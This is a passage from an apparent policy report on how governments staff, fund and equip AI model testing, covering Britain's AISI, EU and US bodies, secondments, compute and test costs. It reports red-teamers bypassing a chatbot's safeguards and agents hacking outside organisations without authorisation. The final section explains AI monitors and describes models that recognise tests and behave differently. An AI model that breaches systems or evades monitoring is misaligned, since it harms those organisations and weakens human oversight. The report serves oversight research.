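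The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the consequences in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It praised AISI's expertise but stressed that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen if AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to demand access or stop a release.

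Britain should be among the first countries with precise AI rules if capacity were enough to produce them, but ministers have instead chosen more testing and diplomacy. In October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider adding protections against AI risks to a cyber security bill, including ways to identify and report near misses. That bill is not a general law on frontier model developers, and mainly covers essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and the companies that run their computer systems.

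At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He offered companies AISI's help with evaluations but announced no law requiring them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions another £500 million for projects that include testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils from cyberattacks. Britain's capacity is therefore likely to keep growing while its legal authority stays much the same.

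The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's reasons on 6 December. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. It also cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports Reynolds's view that domestic legislation cannot slow the most advanced AI.

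A strong testing body can make a binding law less likely, which reverses the usual argument about capacity. AISI has skilled staff and money, but it depends on foreign companies for access. A government in that position may protect the capacity it has by not legislating.

Ministers have some grounds for this fear. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and reversed the request only in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration interrupted the arrangement without passing a law or giving Britain any say.

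But the same episode weakens the case for relying on goodwill, because Britain had passed no frontier AI law and its access was interrupted anyway. A legal right to test models sold in Britain would at least give companies a reason to cooperate that did not depend on the US government's attitude. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience partly supports him, because most leading Western developers signed its code of practice instead of leaving the market. But Britain is a smaller market, so a developer would lose less by withholding a model there.

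Huber and McCarty's model does little to explain why Britain has no AI law, because it predicts inaction where the bureaucracy is weak. A lack of political will and dependence on American companies explain the absence better. Some ministers may also prefer to attract AI investment, which would lead to the same policy however good AISI was.

### Comparing capacity and rules

The table sorts the three cases by the regulator's technical capacity and the kind of rule it adopted. Without the EU's AI Act, one cell would be empty.

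| | Blunt rule | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | American limits on encryption keys in the 1990s | Britain has precise tests for frontier models, but no law that makes companies take them or act on the results |
| **Low capacity** | American trading pauses, introduced in 2010 | The EU's rules for frontier models, which are detailed but have few people to enforce them |

Britain only partly fits its cell, because it has the means to apply a precise rule but has not adopted one. Officials kept the trading pauses because they work quickly and a mistaken pause does little harm. The pauses seem to fit the capacity argument best, since regulators introduced them when they could not explain what had just happened, but they remained after MIDAS and the audit trail had given officials much better data. If ignorance had been the main reason for the pauses, that data should have led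 officials to replace them.

Cases where a capable government chose a blunt rule most need another explanation, because a shortage of expertise cannot account for them. For encryption, the best explanation is that officials wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading and had only export law to do it with. More cryptographers would have helped them judge which products to restrict, but would not have given them a reason to restrict fewer.

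The EU is a more direct problem for the claim that missing capacity leads to blunt rules, unless the AI Act turns out to work like a blunt rule in practice. The table doesn't show how common each combination is, because it includes encryption and Britain as hard cases for the capacity argument.

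## Hiring, seconding and paying technical experts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired many people who could earn far more at AI companies. The EU and the United States have found such people much harder to hire. Governments can pay more, hire faster or borrow experts through secondments, which are temporary postings with a right to return to the old employer. Secondments can bring in skills quickly, but some of the experts will go back to companies whose products they examined.

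### Why AI specialists are hard to recruit

AISI advertises technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000). The US Tech Force, which brings technologists into the federal government, offers $135,000 to $195,000, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025). The top of that range is just below the 2025 ceiling of the ordinary federal pay scale, $195,200. The AISI and Tech Force ranges both overlap with the $150,000 to $182,000 that Stein and colleagues give as the market salary for a deep-learning engineer in 2024, so governments can sometimes compete for ordinary engineers on salary, though not on company shares.

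Governments cannot compete on pay for the most sought-after researchers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Someone who takes AISI's top salary instead of $2 million a year earns about 90% less.

Hiring is also slow. LawAI's *US Tech Force* estimates that the ordinary federal process takes about 100 days. Security clearance takes the average new recruit another two to six months or more, and foreign business ties can lengthen the investigation. If clearance starts only after hiring, a candidate waits five to nine months, and many will have accepted another job by then.

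Personnel departments can also reject qualified candidates. Pahlka (2024), of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes how Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a 2017 contest to find flaws in Defense Department software, then applied for a job there. The personnel officer rejected him after failing to see how the programming tools on his résumé matched the job description. When the technical team intervened, Cable was told to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and come back. He got the job after more senior officials stepped in.

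Letting engineers assess engineering candidates would have prevented this, and a federal pilot that did so produced better recruits. But an agency needs engineers already on staff to assess candidates, so the first few are the hardest to hire.

Many researchers also want to work on the newest models with plenty of computing power. AISI can offer both, but The New York Times notes that its staff do not learn how companies train their top models. Researchers who want to build a reputation need to publish. CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations of particular systems, which probably makes it less attractive to them.

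Recruitment is likely to be hardest when the industry is growing fastest. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* sets out a model in which banks draw the best workers out of regulation during financial booms, and misbehaviour increases. The same pressure would apply to AI, where the companies that most need oversight are also hiring most aggressively.

### How Britain staffed its institute

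The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times puts its total staff at roughly 100, while Voss's figure of more than 150 in early 2025 probably included everyone. The government has backed AISI with £360 million, which must cover several years because ABC News' comparison with CAISI implies an annual budget of around £60 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

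The institute pays more than ordinary civil service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to a fairly normal base salary. AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists these rates:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
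| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At level 7, the allowance makes up almost half of total pay. The post falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists because it requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary, which limits the long-term cost of the exemption.

AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, and its leaders have included people from GCHQ, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It can consider applicants of any nationality for some posts, though it strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check. Some staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses), joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

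The New York Times reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's first Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the model's announcement.

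More money will not solve every staffing problem. £120 million would pay for about 720 person-years of work at the top salary plus pension, although much of it will presumably go on other things. Particular people are harder to replace. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The following month the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, including a call for expressions of interest in the post of research director. It had an interim director in May and two directors by November, when Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) signed a letter to the Prime Minister. AISI has survived these changes so far, but a younger or smaller body might not.

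### Contract posts in Brussels and special hiring in Washington

The EU's AI Office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, temporary staff on a pay scale that EU law sets for all such posts. The office has no obvious equivalent of AISI's technical allowance. The Commission can usually employ contract agents for no more than six years, so specialists who have become very good at the job must then win a permanent post or leave. They must normally be citizens of a member state, which rules out most American, British, Indian and Chinese researchers.

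The House bill on CAISI still caps the number of "critical technical experts". According to Roll Call, its sponsor dropped his attempt to lift the cap after conceding that the right number was not yet clear. Legislators have reasons to limit special posts, since an agency could otherwise use them to hire favoured candidates or avoid the normal rules altogether. But CAISI's main job is testing models, so experts would make up much of any adequate staff. A cap below 20 would be too low even for the smallest testing staff implied by Stein and colleagues' estimates.

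Job security used to be an advantage of government work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025), the Trump administration shed more than 300,000 jobs in 2025. The administration also turned the US Digital Service, which had brought experienced technologists into government for short stints, into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that many of the service's staff then resigned or lost their jobs. An engineer considering CAISI, which lost two directors within four months, has good reason to ask whether the job will still exist in two years.

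### How secondments work

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an American law from 1970, lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations. It does not cover ordinary companies. The agency and the home employer agree how to split the cost.

The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in December 2025, aims to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, and to draw its experienced managers mainly from partner companies. The first partners included OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Google's public sector business and Nvidia, but not Anthropic, according to Intelligence Community News' *OPM launches US Tech Force*. OPM says the companies nominate employees for temporary service and help create routes into the private sector for people who finish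 the programme.

In the EU, seconded national experts usually come from member states' public administrations, though the Commission can also accept people from universities and non-profit research bodies. They work inside the Commission while their home employers keep paying their salaries. The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office part-time. The panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous general-purpose model, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate models.

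| Scheme | Who pays | How long | Main conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and home employer agree a split | Up to two years, extendable by two | Federal conflict-of-interest law applies |
| US Tech Force | The agency | One to two years | Unpaid leave or resignation; officials review shareholdings case by case |
| EU seconded national experts | The home employer pays the salary, the Commission usually pays living allowances | Up to two years at first, normally four at most | Experts must declare conflicts and take no instructions from their employer |
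| EU scientific panel | Members keep their main jobs; the Commission can pay for particular tasks | Two years, renewable | Members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests |

The Tech Force is by far the largest American programme of this kind. LawAI notes that an earlier drive to recruit AI talent hired about 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps, a similar scheme for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group. But the Tech Force gives agencies no money, so they have to pay salaries from their existing budgets, which could leave accepted candidates without jobs. This happened in an older scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, in which agencies paid OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired. About half of the finalists in its last ten years did not get a federal post.

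The programme may also do little to help the government test frontier models. Its listed projects include modernising computer systems, building applications and introducing AI into agencies, but not evaluating AI models. LawAI argues that evaluation would fit the programme well and might attract better candidates, since national security experience is hard to get outside government. Unless the administration adopts that suggestion, most Tech Force engineers will improve the government's use of AI but not its ability to regulate it.

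### Evidence that officials favour future employers

Some of the clearest evidence on divided loyalty comes from patent examiners, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Some later join the law firms that file the applications. An American examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start on up to $160,000.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million American patent decisions to the later careers of the examiners who made them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The pattern held when the researchers compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit,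 so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. They favoured future employers more in years when private firms were hiring heavily. Those who later left for law firms also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed in government did not. These patterns are harder to explain if examiners simply came to admire certain firms' work, approved more of it and later applied to join them.

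Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that this leniency let weaker inventions through. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the pattern does not require an explicit deal, because an unspoken understanding would produce the same data.

### Evidence from bank regulators

Research on bank regulators partly contradicts the view that officials earn private-sector jobs by going easy on banks. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online career profiles of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared movements in and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. When enforcement was strict, more people left for the private sector, and many more joined the regulators. If leniency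 earned officials jobs, fewer should have left at such times.

Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. These officials have no reason to be lenient, but they may benefit from making rules more complex than necessary. An AI tester could similarly gain by designing an elaborate test that companies would later pay the tester to explain.

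Duchin and Wang (2024) similarly found that senior federal regulators who moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly and produced more complex ones. This does not establish that the prospect of a private job made them stricter, since busy agencies may recruit more people from business.

The banking study measures enforcement by state and year, so it cannot rule out that an examiner was strict with most banks and kind to one. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". The study also relies on people who posted their careers on a networking site, who may change jobs more often than others. The patent study is stronger evidence on favouritism because it follows individual decisions, but the banking study is still a reason not to assume that everyone who plans to leave will be soft on industry.

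AI evaluators usually work in teams, and a colleague can rerun a test if the result looks suspiciously good, while a junior patent examiner decides almost alone because supervisors mostly approve the results with little checking. But only a few companies build frontier models, and they pay far more than government does. Company secondees also know which employer they may return to, whereas most patent examiners could only guess where they might work next.

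### Safeguards and their cost in recruits

Recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests, deters the fewest recruits. American criminal law already bars officials from work that would directly affect the finances of a company with which they have arranged future employment, unless they obtain a waiver. An engineer on leave from OpenAI should therefore not evaluate OpenAI's models. Testing a competitor's model is also a problem, because the engineer may learn the competitor's secrets and OpenAI may benefit from a harsh verdict. Because the industry has so few companies, thorough recusal would keep an engineer seconded from one of them out of nearly all decisions about particular frontier models.

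Cooling-off periods address the problem of future jobs more directly by delaying a move to industry. Over five years, former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission filed 789 notices disclosing plans to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving, according to a count cited by Chicago Booth Review.

But a long ban can be expensive for the recruit. Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year at an AI company but takes a two-year government post at $195,000 a year. She gives up $1.61 million. If she must then spend a year in a university job at the same salary before joining a company, the cost rises to about $2.4 million.

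Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify such bans, since a ban may deter talented people from joining and the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators already struggle to keep staff. About 88% of people who entered bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who entered two decades later. People with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. A narrower rule would let former testers take research jobs at AI companies but stop them from dealing with their old agency on their new employer's behalf. This would protect the agency from lobbying by former colleagues while deterring few recruits. It would not stop a tester from being lenient in the hope of a research job.

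Making officials sell their shares removes a current conflict of interest, but in AI it can be so costly that few engineers would do it for a two-year posting. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, before some dilution from new investment.

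The Tech Force is more generous. It expects that participants will be able to keep unvested shares and options, subject to a review of each case. This makes sense for an engineer repairing a benefits website, but it would be a poor rule for someone who tests frontier models, because a single bad result could reduce the value of their own shares.

Secondees from universities are better candidates for judging models because their employers usually have no product under examination. But they may know less about how companies train the newest systems, and some hope to join those companies later. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel adds that academic partners may depend on industry funding. Disclosing that funding and having a second team repeat important tests would deal with much of this risk without turning many candidates away.

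### What borrowed staff can and cannot do

Secondees can run tests, build testing software and write criteria for judging the results. A company engineer can also explain how developers hide weaknesses in a safety report, which an official might otherwise take years to learn. Other staff can later use what secondees produce. Anthropic promised under the June 2026 settlement to send staff to work with government testers, and they can help in the same way as long as government employees reach the conclusions.

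If an engineer on a two-year posting spends the first six months waiting for clearance to use classified benchmarks, a quarter of the posting has passed before that work begins. LawAI recommends interim clearances for people whose first checks raise no concerns, which would save much of this time.

Short postings are a bad fit for enforcement. Italy's case against OpenAI lasted about three years, so an expert who joined at the start on a two-year secondment would have left about a year before the appeal ended. The agency would have needed someone else to explain the technical evidence to the court, while the company could keep the same engineers and lawyers throughout.

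Turnover also takes up the time of the remaining staff. If everyone on a team of 40 is on a two-year posting, the team must replace 20 people a year. If half are instead permanent staff who stay for six years, the median time that Lucca and colleagues found in bank regulation, it needs about 13 replacements a year. The team also always has somebody who remembers why an earlier test failed or what a company promised last time.

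Von Knebel warns that outside expertise can make a regulator more dependent if its own staff do not learn from it. The regulator can prevent this by pairing each secondee with a permanent official and requiring both to document their tests. The government can also offer good secondees a job. LawAI suggests giving people who complete the Tech Force up to three years to apply for permanent posts without competing against the general public.

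Governments can also send their own staff out to learn. Singapore rotates some civil servants through private companies, and LawAI proposes adding similar exchanges to the Tech Force. An official who spends a year at an AI company may return with some sympathy for it, but also brings what they learned back to the government.

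## Public computing power, access to models and testing tools

Even a well-staffed government team cannot test an AI model without computing power, access to the model and a reliable testing method. Politicians tend to announce computing power first, because a supercomputer is easy to show to the public and seems useful for everything.

A public supercomputer cannot run a closed model such as GPT-5.6, because OpenAI keeps the weights. An agency that obtained the weights would gain little without machines large enough to run them. With both, it could still get a wrong answer from a poor test, as regulators did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The regulators had laboratories and could examine any car, but software in the cars detected the standard laboratory test and cut emissions only while it ran. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on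 the road.

### Who can use public computing power

Public compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and provides to researchers or its own staff. The main American programme, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in 2024. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make it permanent, Roll Call reports. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the CAISI bill, presented it as a service for researchers and students. He worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies.

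The National Science Foundation (NSF) has meanwhile expanded the programme. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new operations centre meant to give researchers more computing power. UC San Diego and UT Austin will run it together, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). The NSF is also setting up regional hubs for researchers, students and educators, starting with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). If the $100 million for the hubs were split evenly, each would get $10 million, as much as Congress appropriated for CAISI in fiscal 2026.

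Little of this is meant for regulators. A 2023 version of the bill listed federal agencies among the eligible users, so CAISI might be able to apply for computing time. But it would have to compete with thousands of scientists. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need such machines and the price of hardware are rising faster than public investment.

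Britain has made the clearest provision of computing power for a testing body. Its AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and a smaller one in Cambridge, and the government promised AISI priority access when it founded the institute in 2023. Academics and companies use most of the remaining capacity. The promise does not cover the regulators that would have to enforce British rules.

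By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support. Public authorities may apply for time on the EU's supercomputers, but the factories exist mainly to help start-ups, small companies and researchers build AI. The AI Office could use the factories to test any model it had a copy of.

When the government tests a closed model, the developer's servers do most of the computing, so the government mainly needs money to pay for the queries. Public computing power is more useful for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials can run and modify these models without asking permission, and the developer never learns what they tested.

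### What it costs to test one model

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its published price was $5 per million tokens the model read and $25 per million it wrote. The estimate below applies those prices to a benchmark of 600 questions, the same number as DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISSI. The other quantities are assumptions.

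Testing a model as an agent costs far more than asking it a list of questions. A model that tries to break into a practice network may take hundreds of steps, rereading much of its earlier work at each one. One attempt might read 5 million tokens and write 100,000, which would cost $27.50 ($25 for reading and $2.50 for writing).

| Test | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark of 600 questions, each asked ten times (1,000 tokens read and 4,000 written per run) | 6,000 | $630 |
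| One set of 100 agent tasks, each tried ten times | 1,000 | $27,500 |
| Twenty benchmarks and 20 sets of agent tasks | 140,000 | $562,600 |
| The same tests on three versions of the model | 420,000 | $1.69 million |

Developers often change a model shortly before release, so testing three versions is realistic. Discounts for rereading the same text could cut the bill considerably, while a model that costs five times as much would raise it to $8.4 million.

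Staff may cost more than tokens in model testing. The practitioners Stein and colleagues interviewed expected the four demanding kinds of test to take 40 to 400 person-months per model. At the paper's market salaries, that work would cost between $500,000 and $6.1 million.

Training costs far more than testing. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. Training would then take

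10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the bill is roughly $139 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 comparable chips, would need about a year and a half to do it.

The test runs therefore cost about 1.2% as much as the training, or 1.6% to 5.6% with the testers' salaries included. A developer could easily afford this, but some governments could not. Testing six models this way would cost $10.1 million, as much as Congress gave CAISI for all of fiscal 2026. A fee on developers would solve the problem without a large public programme, and New York already plans to charge large developers for the running costs of its new office.

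### What each level of access can establish

An examiner who can only send questions to the public product is testing the model and its filters together. If the product doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may lack the information, it may have refused to answer, or a classifier may have blocked the question. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifier.

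A developer can switch off a model's filters for an examiner and reveal its raw written reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR. The examiner can then measure what the model can do and see whether its reasoning mentions the test. But the model may still refuse or do worse than it could.

With the weights and permission to modify them, the examiner can briefly train the model to answer the questions it refuses. If a little training produces expert answers, the knowledge was probably already in the model. The examiner can also keep the questions secret by running the model on government machines, and can compare the weights with those on the company's servers to see whether the public is using the version that passed. The Banbury centre spent years trying to establish the same thing for Huawei's equipment.

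Training records and internal logs provide information about the company as well as the model. They can show that test questions were in the training data, which would make a high score meaningless, or that staff saw a dangerous ability and left it out of a report.

| Access | What an examiner can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | The product gave a dangerous answer | Why it refused other questions, and whether a different wording would work |
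| Queries without filters, with raw reasoning | What the model can do when it cooperates | Whether it is hiding an ability |
| Weights, with permission to modify them | Whether a little training brings out a hidden ability; whether the tested and public versions match | How the model acquired the ability, and what the company knew |
| Training records, logs and staff | Whether test questions leaked into training; whether the company's reports match its records | Anything that nobody recorded |

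Deeper access creates a security problem, since anyone who stole the weights would have a model that cost more than $100 million to train. An agency that keeps weights needs security as good as the developer's. It could instead examine them on the developer's premises, but the company could then watch what the examiners do. For many tests of ordinary ability, it is enough to query the model with its filters turned off, which carries much less risk.

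### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

On paper, the AI Office has unusually broad rights of access to the models it evaluates. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models and may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed rules went further, listing access to model weights and the computers that host the model, as well as permission to inspect and modify the model.

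So far the office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

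In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face breach, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

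In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

These requests make sensible use of a small staff, because a few officials can write a letter that takes a company weeks to answer. They also improve on voluntary disclosure, since the company has to reply, but the answers are still the company's own account. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing use and test results.

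By early December there was no public sign that the office had used Article 92 to evaluate a model itself. The article allows an evaluation to check compliance when a company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, so the current requests could lead to one.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that the EU could also take much stronger measures in extreme cases, such as restricting, withdrawing or even recalling models. Recalling a model without testing it would repeat the American government's problem with Fable 5, because officials could not say how dangerous the model was or what test result would let it return. The AI Office has the authority to evaluate the model first and ask for a specific fix, but it needs enough staff to find out what needs fixing.

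### Help from the companies under examination

Governments without their own computing power may accept it from developers. In the June settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic offered American testers a "significant compute allocation" along with staff and early access. It also proposed to contribute tests and software that the government could use across the industry.

The offer is useful because a developer's engineers often know best how to get good performance from their own model, and testers who fail to do that will underestimate the danger. The computing power is a smaller favour than it sounds, since tests of a closed model would usually run on the developer's servers anyway.

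Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide or for how long. A company that leaves those terms open can reduce the allocation after an unwelcome finding without openly refusing anything. It may also be able to see the test questions as they pass through its servers, and could then train its next model on them. If a developer contributes its own tests, they are likely to cover the dangers it already handles well, and its competitors would have to take the same tests.

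Computing power is the easiest part of the offer to replace because it costs under $2 million a model. A government could pay the list price or charge every developer a fee that goes into a common fund, like the one researchers in Gujarat used to pay pollution auditors. Access is harder to replace, because a government cannot buy an unreleased model from a company that refuses to share it. A legislature with little money would therefore do better to secure a right of access before building a supercomputer.

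### Tests built with contractors

A good test can serve many regulators, so it makes sense to share the cost of writing one. In July 2026 the American standards institute, NIST, announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should keep developers from training on the answers, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the questions are good.

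CAISSI has also worked with contractors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a particular protein. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right.

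The more useful finding was that models did not refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often than others, although researchers had expected them to. Models usually answered even after flagging a question as potentially dangerous. A regulator could use this finding to write a fairly precise rule, such as requiring a developer to show that its model refuses the riskiest questions more often than the rest. Without such a test, the regulator's options are closer to banning chemistry answers or trusting the developer's filters.

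DualChem has two weaknesses as a public tool. The first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced, and several generations of models came out in that time. Scale is also not a neutral supplier, because Meta, which builds its own large models, bought 49% of the company in 2025, and Scale has sold training data to other developers. The government chose the test's subject and Scale says it leaves policy decisions to officials, but CAISSI still needs people who can judge the questions for themselves.

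The EU relies on contractors even more. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports a €9 million tender in six parts, covering risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the research group FAR.AI says it will spend three years on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its consortium will model how an attack might happen, set thresholds for concern, build benchmarks and test frontier models. According to the European Commission's tender notice, some of the tools will be private to the Commission.

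If the Commission divided the money evenly over six contracts and three years, each contract would be worth €500,000 a year, enough for three or four engineers at market salaries. That would be a useful addition to a unit of 36 but is unlikely to transform it.

One of FAR.AI's partners, SecureBio (2026), had already won a contract to build biological tests for CAISI. Sharing a specialist saves money and may make American and European results easier to compare. But both governments could miss the same danger if SecureBio overlooks it.

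Britain also pays outsiders. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund that AISI used to buy evaluations, aiming to "massively increase" its supply. AISI had engineers who could discard the bad ones, but a regulator without such staff would be unable to judge the tests it bought.

The AI Office is trying to address that problem by scoring outside evaluators on their skill and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which 19 organisations discussed the office's proposal. Evaluators would have to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Developers choose their own evaluators under the EU's code of practice, so low public scores could make it harder for them to use the most lenient evaluators. The office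 has also announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, where experts will discuss access to internal models, training data and incident records (the European Commission's *Call for participants*).

### What more money cannot fix

Answering some questions takes an impractical number of test runs. If a model does nothing dangerous in n independent runs, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs rule out rates above 0.3%, but a model used 100 million times a day could still fail 300,000 of those times. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. At $27.50 each, they would cost $82.5 million, more than half the estimated cost of training.

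That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which is becoming harder to take for granted. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. One common way to monitor an agent is to have another AI model review its actions and written reasoning and block anything suspicious.

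During AISI's pre-release model testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make monitoring possible (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). They found many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI had already warned in May that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Repeating the test would then make the result more precise but still wrong, as more laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars would have done. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, compare the results with records of real use, or look for signs of deception inside the model. The last two require deeper access than most governments have, and none of these methods can yet reliably show whether a model behaves differently when tested.

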